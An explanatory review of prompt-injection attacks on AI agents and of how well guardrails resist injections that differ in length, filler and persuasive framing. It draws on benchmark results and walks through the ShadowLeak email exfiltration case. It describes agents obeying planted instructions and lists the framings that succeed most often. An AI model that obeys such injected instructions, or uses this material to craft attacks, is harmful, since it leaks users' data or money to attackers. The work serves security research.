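# How Well Guardrails in AI Agents Resist Injected Instructions of Different Length and Persuasiveness

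## What are injected instructions and agent guardrails?

An AI agent is a language model that receives a task, calls tools such as a web browser or an email client, reads what they return, and then chooses its next action. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants a command (an injected instruction, or injection) in an email, web page or tool result, hoping the agent will carry it out as if the user had asked. The document around the injection is called the host text. A guardrail is anything meant to stop the agent from acting on the injection, such as the model's training, a written warning, a filter or a check on the agent's actions.

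The same injected demand can be anything from one blunt line to several paragraphs of plausible office prose. A guardrail that stops the blunt line may miss the longer, more plausible version, and an agent's average score on a security test may not show the difference.

### The agent loop

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents, defines an agent partly as a system that people check on far less often than it acts. An agent with access to a bank account may therefore move money before anyone looks, whereas people usually have time to correct a chatbot's false statement.

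*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an injected instruction that enters the prompt stays there in later steps unless the program condenses the history.

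The user's request and the stranger's email therefore reach the model in a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Labels in the stream mark who wrote each part, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat the parts differently. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent that attack completely by building queries so that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they predict each token from all the text so far without separating instructions from data. David C concludes that there may never be a full fix and that developers should plan for the remaining risk.

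Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of a text largely from how it sounds, rather than from its label. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. On injected text, the classifiers identified passages written like user messages as user text, even when they were labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when this confusion of injected text with user text was lowest and 70% when it was highest. This is a correlation, but it suggests that wording matters much more than the labels were meant to allow.

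### One attack, step by step

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) uses a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT as its main example. Radware, the security company that discovered the attack, describes it in *ShadowLeak*. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour before writing a report, when it had access to the user's Gmail account.

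The attacker sends the user an email of several hundred words that looks like routine follow-up on a staff restructuring. One of its action items is to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to a web address. The email presents this web address as part of a company compliance system, but the attacker controls it. The email has no effect until the user asks the agent to research the day's emails for anything about a new employee process. The agent then calls its mail tool, which returns the genuine HR email along with the attacker's, and both go into the prompt. If the injection works, the agent next opens the attacker's web address with the employee's details attached. The request leaves from OpenAI's servers, and the user sees no warning and has no chance to object.

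OpenAI reports that the attack worked in 50% of tests with that one user request. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of its final version. Neither gives the number of trials, and Radware had several working variants of the email, so the two figures may be for different versions. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

Before its attack succeeded, Radware planted a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, which the agent recognised as malicious and blocked. A version that passed the request off as the user's own wish also failed. Across its attempts, Radware kept the demand much the same but changed the framing, meaning the reason or style in which an attacker presents a demand. The text also grew longer, and Radware altered several technical details at the same time, so it is unclear from this case alone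 which change mattered.

The user's request also helped the attacker because it was broad and the email matched its topic. Wording an injection to fit the user's task is called tailoring. OpenAI's user guide *Understanding prompt injections* advises against open-ended requests to go through one's email and do whatever is needed, because they make it easier for hidden instructions to mislead the agent.

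### Four kinds of guardrail

Trained resistance is the model's learned tendency to ignore or refuse injections. It acts when the model reads the host text and picks its next step. Much of it goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which proposed ranking sources of text by trust. The application developer's system message comes first, then the user, then third-party content such as search results. Under this ranking, a model should follow only those lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore any others, or refuse if it cannot continue without following them.

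To teach this, Wallace and colleagues used a second model to write injections into search results, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the injection. They simplified drastically by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including kinds absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

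OpenAI currently ranks instructions by source: system, developer, user, then tool. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why it is difficult to train a model to follow this ranking: some conflicts between instructions are matters of opinion, the models that grade the answers make mistakes, and a model in training can score well by refusing nearly everything. In response, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, built a training set of tasks simple enough for a short script to grade. After training on it, a version of GPT-5 Mini improved from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user instructions, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer instructions. These scores come from tests of conflicting messages in a conversation. OpenAI also reports better resistance to injections in tool results, which is closer to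 what an agent needs.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, a study from June 2026, tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on browser tasks, and no attack succeeded in 140 valid multi-step trials. Attacks modelled on several earlier papers, some of which had reported high success rates on older models, failed in all 40 attempts. The models kept resisting when the researchers removed the safety wording from the agents' instructions, so the resistance must come largely from training.

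An in-prompt guardrail is a written warning in the agent's instructions. A developer might put markers around everything a tool returns and tell the model never to obey commands between them, or repeat the user's request after each tool call so that it stays recent in the model's context. These measures take very little effort or compute, but they are text in the same stream as the injection, so they work only to the extent that the model gives them more weight.

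A guard model is a separate classifier or language model that inspects text or actions and can block them. Some guard models check the text that a tool returns before the agent reads it. Others check the action that the agent proposes. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, tests guard models placed just before each tool call runs. A filter on incoming text would have had to recognize the HR email as an attack from its wording alone. OpenAI says that such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. A check on the proposed action has more evidence to use, since sending an employee's address to an unknown website looks odd even if the email gives a convincing reason for it.

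Limits and confirmations on actions do not depend on recognising the injection. A developer can withhold tools that the task does not need, block certain destinations, or have the agent ask the user before it sends anything. David C prefers fixed rules like these to trying to keep malicious text out. He repeats a rule of thumb that a model processing text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party would get. ChatGPT now has Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission. In 2025, Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open.

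Limits on what an agent can do also have gaps. If the user's task is to send emails, the agent needs the same tool that an attacker would want it to misuse. Asking the user to confirm an action protects them only if they read the request before approving it.

Syed and colleagues caution against comparing results across defences that act at different layers. A filter's detection rate and an agent's refusal rate measure different things. Testing the whole system, and measuring only whether the attacker succeeded, at least puts every guardrail on the same scale. Controlled tests are needed to show how much warnings and filters add on that scale.

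### Measuring resistance

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the agent does what the injection asks. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, write it as an average over N trials:

ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Here y is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in a trial and 0 otherwise. An agent that does so in 30 of 200 trials has an ASR of 15%.

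The results depend on what counts as a trial and as a success. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that shaped later practice. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and online banking), each with working tools and invented data. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in that setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The four settings together had 629 cases in the first version, and the total had passed 900 by June 2026, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

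In a typical banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and text that the agent reads during the task contains an injected instruction to send money to the attacker. When the run ends, two pieces of code inspect the state of the simulated accounts. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and the other checks whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

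A low ASR doesn't always mean that the agent resisted the injection. The agent may never have opened the email that contained it. *AgentDojo* places injections in the output of tools that the user's task requires, which makes an encounter, a trial in which the agent actually reads the injection, much more likely. The agent may also have tried to obey the injection and failed. In the 2024 tests, Command R+, a weak model for its time, had an ASR of about 1%, but it also completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks. GPT-4o completed 69% of them and had an ASR of 47.7%. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because they could complete the attacker's task. The newer results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 show that more capable models are not always easier to attack.

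### Why length and persuasiveness matter

According to OpenAI, attackers could once add a direct order to a Wikipedia article, and AI agents that visited the page would often obey it. Plain commands now work much less often. When Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed in 0 to 2% of trials, although gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, obeyed in 26%. Attackers have adapted, and OpenAI finds that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people, more than simple orders to override earlier instructions.

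An injection with a cover story almost always has to be longer than one without. A bare command fits on one line, while the HR email needed a business context, a list of chores and reasons why the odd one was legitimate. The early benchmarks did not treat length as a variable. Debenedetti and colleagues listed limits on the length and format of injections among possible future improvements.

Whether an injection's length and persuasiveness should matter to a well-trained model depends on what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist injections. It might recognise that a passage came from a tool and ignore any commands in it, in which case a long, persuasive injection should work no better than a short, blunt one. Or it might have memorised what attacks usually look like, in which case its resistance should weaken as the wording departs from familiar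 patterns. They believe that current defences rely mostly on memorisation, citing human testers who break models that have near-perfect benchmark scores. The two explanations predict different results when only the wording changes, so experiments can test them.

Consistent rejection means a low ASR across all lengths and framings, not only on average. To measure it, a tester keeps the demand and the host text fixed and records the ASR for every combination of length and framing. The guardrail rejects injections consistently if the highest ASR stays below a limit the tester set beforehand. An agent that obeys half of all injections regardless of their wording does not meet this definition, even though its ASR is uniform.

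*AgentDojo* tested GPT-4o with four wordings of the same demands and found ASRs of roughly 4%, 5%, 6% and 48%. The mean, about 16%, is far from all four results and understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the wording, since that attacker will choose the last one.

The comparison is only meaningful if other conditions stay fixed, since they can change the ASR just as much. Sakib and colleagues placed an identical injection either in a tool's output or in the tool description that the agent sees beforehand. Gemini 3 Flash's ASR was 8.8% with the injection in the output and 74.6% with it in the description, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. What the injection asks for also matters. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections, on language tasks such as question answering. Given three attempts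 per case, a standard set of attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases. Injections that asked for an answer that looked legitimate but contained an error succeeded in 36.7%.

A low ASR is not enough by itself. An agent that refused to act on anything it read would reject every injection, but it would be useless for most work, because emails and web pages often contain instructions that the user wants it to follow. Refusing one of those instructions is a false alarm. *AgentDojo* therefore also records how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack.

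## Do longer injections get past guardrails more often?

An attack can be long in three ways. The injection can run to several paragraphs, as the fake HR email did. The attacker can surround a short injection with filler, harmless text that only takes up space. Or the host text can be long, like a forty-page report with one planted sentence. The attacker chooses the length of the injection and the filler, but usually can't control the length of the host text.

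A longer injection can include more explanation, repetition and detail, which might make the model more likely to comply, but it also gives a filter more suspicious text to detect. Adding filler or using a longer host text doesn't change the injected demand, but makes it a smaller part of what the model reads.

Many tests cover only a narrow range of lengths. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), a study of defences, the median injection had 16 to 19 words, depending on the task, and the median input had 82 to 330. *MINE* (2026) reports that earlier tests usually used contexts of 100 to 300 words. An 18-word injection makes up about 22% of an 83-word input but under 0.5% of a 4,000-word one.

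A fair test of host text length also needs matched cases, because long documents usually differ from short ones in other ways too. *MINE* expands 694 short passages to an average of 4,032 words while keeping the sentence that answers the user's question, so a tester can run the same defence on the short and long versions of each case.

### A sentence compared with a paragraph

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, Wharton School, April 2026) compared short and long injections in roughly 40,000 trials. Language models graded papers that contained hidden demands for full marks.

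The researchers took 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers from the SSRN repository. The models scored each paper from 0 to 2 on five criteria, for a total out of 10. The researchers anchored the scores toward the middle of the scale to leave room for an injection to raise them.

The short injection was a one-sentence command to ignore earlier instructions and give full points. The long one was a paragraph with the same demand for every criterion and a claim of authority over all earlier instructions. The researchers placed each at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Including a control with no injection, every paper had seven versions, and each model graded each version ten times.

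The researchers ran the frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, with reasoning off and with a low reasoning setting. On average, the injections raised these models' scores by 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. The paragraph had more than twice the effect of the sentence. The researchers used both equally often, so the sentence must have added less than about 1.7 percentage points and the paragraph more than about 3.5. Both effects are small for most grading purposes.

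GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was much easier to influence. The injections raised its scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and the paragraph-long injection was up to six times as effective as the one-sentence injection.

Among the frontier models, only Gemini 3 Pro's scores changed much. In the longer research papers, the paragraph raised them by more than 10 percentage points when it came at the beginning or in the middle, but had no effect at the end. The paragraph affected GPT-4o mini most when it came at the end. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hardly moved in any condition.

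An average change in score can't be read as an ASR, because different patterns of results can produce the same average. Suppose a paper normally gets 6 out of 10 and an injection raises its average score by one point. The model may have given full marks in a quarter of the trials and graded normally in the rest, which resembles an ASR of 25%. It may also have added one point every time, which has no clear equivalent for an agent that either sends the money or doesn't.

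The models in this study were graders without tools. Each read one document and assessed it, and the attacker only wanted to change that assessment. An injected instruction to email a file to a stranger requires a separate action, which may be easier to recognise as unrelated to the task. The study is good evidence that a paragraph-long injection can work better than a single sentence, but its effect sizes may not apply to agents.

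*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) found a much larger gap on older models. In this benchmark, models review papers, screen job applicants, summarise emails and review code, working with documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. For paper review, the researchers wrote five injections of about 10 to 20 words and one of about 130 words that posed as a message from the conference organisers. They wrote similar sets for the other tasks.

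Averaged over the four tasks, the most effective short injection succeeded 33% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 28% on GPT-4o. The long injection succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 79% on GPT-4o. Without any injection, these models produced the attacker's preferred result in fewer than 10% of cases, mostly by approving the code anyway.

Long injections had almost no advantage where short ones already worked well. On the benchmark's real documents, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the default model, short injections succeeded in 83% of cases and long ones in 86%, so an attacker would gain little by writing more than one line.

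Neither study tested a range of lengths between the short injections and the long one. The ASR might rise gradually with each added sentence, or jump once the text is long enough to include a plausible excuse.

### Short injections that work

In *AUTOPI*, published in November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis report results that seem to point the other way. They ran four automated attack methods against Qwen3.6-35B, a current open-weight model, on the *AgentDojo* benchmark. Successful injections had a median length of 31 words for their own method, AutoPI, 70 for AutoDojo, 112 for PIMiner and 219 for Climbing the Hill.

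These figures show that short injections can work on this model, but not that they work more often than long ones, because the lengths of the successful injections depend heavily on the lengths each method tried. AutoPI instructs the model that writes its attacks to produce one short line, so its successes would be short even if longer injections worked more often.

Bayes' rule makes the difference clear:

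P(length | success) = P(success | length) × P(length) / P(success)

The median describes the lengths of successful injections. To learn whether longer injections succeed more often, a tester needs P(success | length), the share of injections of a given length that succeed. Calculating that share also requires the lengths of the failed injections.

If an attacker tries 900 short injections, of which 10% work, and 100 long ones, of which 50% work, then 90 short injections and 50 long ones succeed. The median successful injection is short, even though a long one is five times as likely to succeed.

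The methods' overall success rates don't show whether longer injections work better either. On three of *AgentDojo*'s four settings, Climbing the Hill, which used the longest injections, succeeded in 96.9% of cases, PIMiner in 81.7% and AutoDojo in 62.2%. Two versions of AutoPI that search with short lines succeeded in 50.8% and 73.6%, the second after many more attempts per case. This looks like a partial rise with length, but the methods made different numbers of attempts, and Climbing the Hill and PIMiner also had training before the attack.

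Very short injections occasionally worked on a more resistant model too. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoDojo succeeded in 4 of 57 cases with up to 30 attempts at each, and all four successes used the bare demand with no framing. Four successes are too few to estimate a rate, but it would be unsafe to assume that current models no longer obey plain injections and test only long, elaborate ones.

### Filler around the injection

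*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that splits an instruction into incomplete pieces and hides them in filler, so the agent has to put them back together. The study varied the amount of filler directly. It tested seven models as agents in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments, with 81 cases per model.

The average attack success rate was 54.1% with 2,000 tokens of filler (about 1,500 words), 56.4% with 4,000, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000. Using eight times as much filler therefore raised the rate by less than seven percentage points, with no increase between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

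The average hides differences between the environments:

| Filler (tokens) | Email | GitHub | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 52.9% | 40.2% |
| 4,000 | 64.6% | 56.6% | 48.1% |
| 8,000 | 69.8% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| 16,000 | 67.2% | 55.0% | 60.3% |

Only Slack rose at every step. GitHub rose and then fell back, while the results for email moved up and down without a trend.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether filler helps an ordinary injection, which states the whole demand in one place. They used the four models that had shown the largest gains from the split attack. Ordinary injections succeeded in 29.3% of cases without filler and 25.3% with 8,000 tokens of it. The success rate fell on GPT-5.1, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma-4-31B, and rose only on Qwen-3.6-27B, from 9.9% to 18.5%. Padding an ordinary injection therefore doesn't reliably improve an attacker's results.

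On the same four models, by contrast, split instructions never succeeded without filler but succeeded in 75.3% of cases with 8,000 tokens of it. The average success rate was already about 70% at 2,000 tokens, and it was about 70% again at 16,000. This attack seems to need some filler but to gain little from more than 2,000 tokens.

An automated search rewrote the pieces separately for each amount of filler, using up to 129 agent runs per case, so each figure describes the best attack the search found at that length. The experiment shows what a persistent attacker can achieve with a given amount of filler, not the effect of adding filler to a fixed injection.

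### Long host texts

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a file's length is related to how well an agent resists an injection inside it. They placed identical injections in 15 files taken from coding projects and recorded how often an agent running GPT-5.4 obeyed the injections when it encountered them.

The agent obeyed slightly less often in longer files, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The Spearman correlation between file length and ASR was −0.34. This correlation is +1 if ASR always rises with length, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if the rankings of files by length and by ASR are unrelated. If length and ASR were unrelated, about 22% of such samples would still show a correlation at least this strong.

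With fifteen files, only a strong correlation, beyond about ±0.5, would pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.7 to +0.2, so a strong rise in ASR with file length is unlikely, but a substantial fall is possible.

The kind of file mattered more than its length. GPT-5.4 followed injections in documentation files, such as a project's README, 2.6 times as often as the same injections in code or data files. Longer user tasks were also clearly associated with lower ASR. The agent followed the injection in 23.8% of encounters on coding tasks with a single part, compared with 12.2% on tasks with two or three parts and 10.7% on tasks with four or five. The groups contained different tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

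These results come from an agent whose resistance depends mainly on its own training. In *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues found that the amount of host text had a much stronger effect on two other defences. The first is Meta-SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra training against injections. The second is PromptLocate, a filter that tries to find an injection and delete it before the model reads the text. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and kept the host paper and the injection fixed while varying how much of the paper they supplied.

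| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Without a defence, the model followed the injected instruction nearly every time even with the abstract alone, so the attack success rate (ASR) had almost no room to rise. In-prompt guardrails left the ASR at 90% or more at every length. Longer text weakened the defences that worked on the abstract. Testing Meta-SecAlign 8B only on abstracts would have suggested that it stopped the attack completely.

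The size of this increase is uncertain because the figures for the full paper are identical to the averages over all four tasks in the benchmark, so they may not describe paper review alone. The separate results for paper review are higher, at 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for Meta-SecAlign 8B. Both sets of figures are much higher than those for the abstract.

Liu and colleagues suggest two possible causes, and both may contribute. The added text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on. It may also change where the injection sits relative to the trusted instructions, and so how much each influences the model. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also used single documents that the model read in one pass, without tools or further steps, so it doesn't show how well the same defences would work in an agent that collects a long context piece by piece.

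Long text also creates a problem for the guard models that check it. Liu and colleagues split documents into segments and rejected a whole document if the detector flagged any segment. Most detectors caught more injections with smaller segments than with larger ones, but they also produced many more false alarms.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability a, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a document with m segments is

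1 − (1 − a)^m

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, a harmless document with 40 segments has about a 33% chance of being rejected. A detector that seems accurate on short passages can therefore be impractical for long reports.

Long host text may also have weakened Gemini 3 Pro's resistance in the Wharton tests, since its large score increases appeared in the research papers, which were longer than the student papers. But the two sets of papers also differed in subject and quality, and the researchers did not test shortened research papers to isolate the effect of length.

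### Does success rise steadily with length?

A steady rise means that the ASR goes up, or at least doesn't fall, each time the text gets longer. Seeing one requires at least three lengths, so the Wharton comparison of a sentence with a paragraph can't show it. The filler experiment has four, and its results differ by model:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.9% | 53.1% | 58.0% | 66.7% |
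| GPT-5.1 | 55.6% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 65.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 39.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.6% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 65.4% | 74.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% |

Only GPT-4.1's ASR increased at every step. For GPT-5.6-Luna, Qwen-3.6-27B and Ministral-3-14B, ASR stayed level at some steps and rose at the others. GPT-5.1's ASR rose up to 8,000 tokens, then dropped by 16 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B followed the injected instructions about nine times in ten, regardless of the amount of filler.

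Many of these differences could be due to chance. With 81 cases, an ASR near 60% has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Luna's increase from 8.6% to 14.8% means that 12 attacks succeeded instead of 7.

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that these patterns are not fixed traits of the models. They spread the pieces and the filler over separate tool outputs, and compared totals of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. At the longer length, the ASR fell from 70.4% to 59.3% for GPT-4.1 and rose from 55.6% to 77.8% for GPT-5.1. When the pieces were in one document, GPT-4.1's ASR had risen between these two lengths and GPT-5.1's had fallen. GPT-5.6-Luna never carried out the spread-out attack at either length.

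The clearest steady rise is therefore for Meta-SecAlign 8B and PromptLocate as the host text grows, and both results rest on an old, small model. None of these experiments found a clear steady rise for a current frontier model, but they also had little chance of finding one. In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 obeyed the injected instructions in 0.6% of encounters, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did, so file length could hardly have made a measurable difference.

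These models may still follow some injections in a long text. In *LongPIBench*, the 130-word injection that claimed authority and its counterparts for the other tasks had an average ASR of 61% on GPT-5.6, compared with 8% when there was no attack. Liu and colleagues did not repeat their context-length test on GPT-5.6, so we can't tell from this figure whether long documents made the model more vulnerable. An attack that succeeds about half the time would be a good starting point for such a test, because its ASR can rise or fall with length.

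## Do more persuasive injections succeed more often?

The long injections in the Wharton and *LongPIBench* tests also claimed authority, so length may not be the only reason they worked better. In experiments that kept the demand fixed, changes such as a different stated reason, a different apparent sender, or a better fit between the injection and the user's task have moved the ASR by 50 percentage points or more. But openly persuasive wording doesn't always help. In one test, GPT-4o never obeyed an injection that cited an urgent IT audit, but it always obeyed some versions that presented the same demand as a dull technical step.

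### What "more persuasive" can mean

A tester could call several kinds of change to an injection "more persuasive", but they needn't have the same effect. An attacker can give a reason for the demand, such as an audit, or claim authority by posing as an administrator. The attacker can also use a social cue, such as stating that other users have already completed the step, or make the demand look like part of the user's task.

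*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, uses "social engineering" to mean any reason to comply that the injected text gives in ordinary prose. The term covers claims of authority (such as a sender claiming to be the boss), emotional appeals, urgency and threats, pretexts, appeals to earlier commitments, social proof (the claim that others have complied) and arguments. The survey puts text that gives the model a new role or "mode" in a separate category, scenario framing, and fake system labels in another, structural spoofing.

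Other researchers classify injections differently. *OI-Bench* (2026), which adds an answer option containing misleading instructions to multiple-choice questions, sorts 16 types of instruction into appeals to authority, rewards, threats and a miscellaneous group. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier classifications and found that no two categorized how attacks are constructed in the same way. None of the more than 20 public injection datasets they surveyed used a standard set of categories.

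Even an agreed set of categories would not be a scale, because the definitions don't establish whether, for example, a claim of authority is more persuasive than a deadline. Ranking framings by their ASR would be circular, since the most persuasive framing would then succeed most often by definition. People could rate the injections before the experiments, but their ratings would measure what persuades people, and models may react differently. The main experiments therefore compare types of framing, not degrees of persuasiveness.

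Most injections also mix several techniques. In a sample of 4,663 templates from public benchmarks, Damianakis and Psounis found a median of three techniques per template. For example, *AgentDojo*'s most successful wording is written as a message from the user and placed inside a tag that makes it look like an official notice to the model. Its high ASR could come from the supposed sender, the tag or the combination.

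### A more forceful command

*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) includes an early comparison of two injection wordings. It pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker demands, giving 1,054 cases, and tests every case in two versions. The plain version contains only the demand. The reinforced version begins with a fixed sentence that marks the demand as important and orders the agent to ignore all earlier instructions.

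| Agent | Plain | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted to use tools | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to use tools | 23.7% | 39.8% |
| Claude-2, prompted to use tools | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned to use tools | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to use tools | 3.8% | 8.4% |

These figures exclude malformed outputs. The reinforcement doubled the ASR of one GPT-4 agent and made almost no difference to the other, so its effect depended on how the developers had taught the model to use tools as well as on the wording. Of the 20 agents in the main results, all except Claude-2 had a higher ASR with the reinforcement.

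Zhan and colleagues also counted how often an agent's output contained words such as "privacy" or "permission", which suggest it had detected a risk. The reinforced version raised this count too, and Claude-2 was among the agents with the highest counts. The researchers suggest that the extra sentence pushes the agent to obey but also makes the demand look more like an attack. If so, whether the ASR rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger in a given model.

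The reinforced version is more forceful but gives the agent no reason to comply, and Damianakis and Psounis found no social engineering in the benchmark's templates. But some of the plain demands already mention an innocent purpose, such as a mortgage payment. The experiment therefore measures how an emphatic override command affects models from 2023 and early 2024, and provides little evidence about persuasion in the usual sense.

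### Seven principles of persuasion

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025; appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) tested persuasion directly. It used working copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, with three ordinary tasks for each. In one task, the user asks for the details of a calendar event, but the attacker has replaced the event's location with text urging the agent to click a link. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the link, which leads to a site the attacker controls.

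Each injection combines one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven persuasion principles with one of five technical tricks, such as fake reasoning steps or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Pairing the 35 resulting templates with 18 tasks gives 630 pairs. The injections vary little in length, averaging 787 characters (roughly 130 words) with a standard deviation of 98 characters.

Of the 3,780 attacks, 948 (25%) succeeded. The attack success rate was 13% for GPT-5, 17% for Llama 4 Maverick, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama's rate was low partly because it was less capable, completing only 22% of its ordinary tasks compared with 89% for GPT-5.

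Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the successful attacks, such as 18.1% for social proof. Converting these shares into success rates requires the number of trials per principle, which is 540 (18 tasks × 5 tricks × 6 models).

| Principle | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof (others have done it) | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency (you have done it before) | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity (a favour in return) | 134 | 25% |
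| Scarcity (time is running out) | 130 | 24% |
| Authority (an official requires it) | 130 | 24% |
| Liking (a friendly, appreciative tone) | 113 | 21% |
| Unity (we belong to the same group) | 99 | 18% |

The gap between social proof and unity is about 14 percentage points. If the trials were independent, its margin of error would be about ±5 points. But the same tasks and templates recur across models, so the real uncertainty is larger. Each principle also appears in only five templates, so the difference may come from particular phrases rather than the principles themselves.

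All 630 pairs use a persuasion principle, so the benchmark can show that some principles worked better than others, but not that persuasion worked better than a plain demand. It doesn't measure how often unpersuasive versions with the same links and tricks would have succeeded, which could be 5% of trials or 25%.

The technical tricks made about as much difference as the principles. Each trick appeared in 756 trials. The order to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in 15% of them and role-play in 20%, while the other three tricks succeeded in 30% or 31%. An order to ignore earlier instructions is the kind of command that had doubled GPT-4's ASR in 2024, but it was the least successful of the five tricks on these newer models.

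The most effective principle also varied by model. Social proof and consistency accounted for the most successes against GPT-5, authority against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and reciprocity against Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the restaurant site, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked through a notice that claimed to be official policy, but when the injection offered a friendly shortcut, the model told the user that the reviews looked suspicious. Korgul and colleagues infer that its training prepared it better for manipulation by individuals than for institutional language. They base this on a few selected runs, and a single run may not be representative, since Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked in one run and refused in another with an identical injection.

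Some evidence suggests that attacks rank in a similar order of strength across models. Of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, 90% also succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose overall attack success rate was only 20%. Attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against the other models 39% of the time on average. An attack that gets past a resistant model therefore tends to get past weaker ones. But an attack here includes the task, the place where the text appears and the button or link, so this order may have little to do with how persuasive the text is.

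### Fitting the injection to the task

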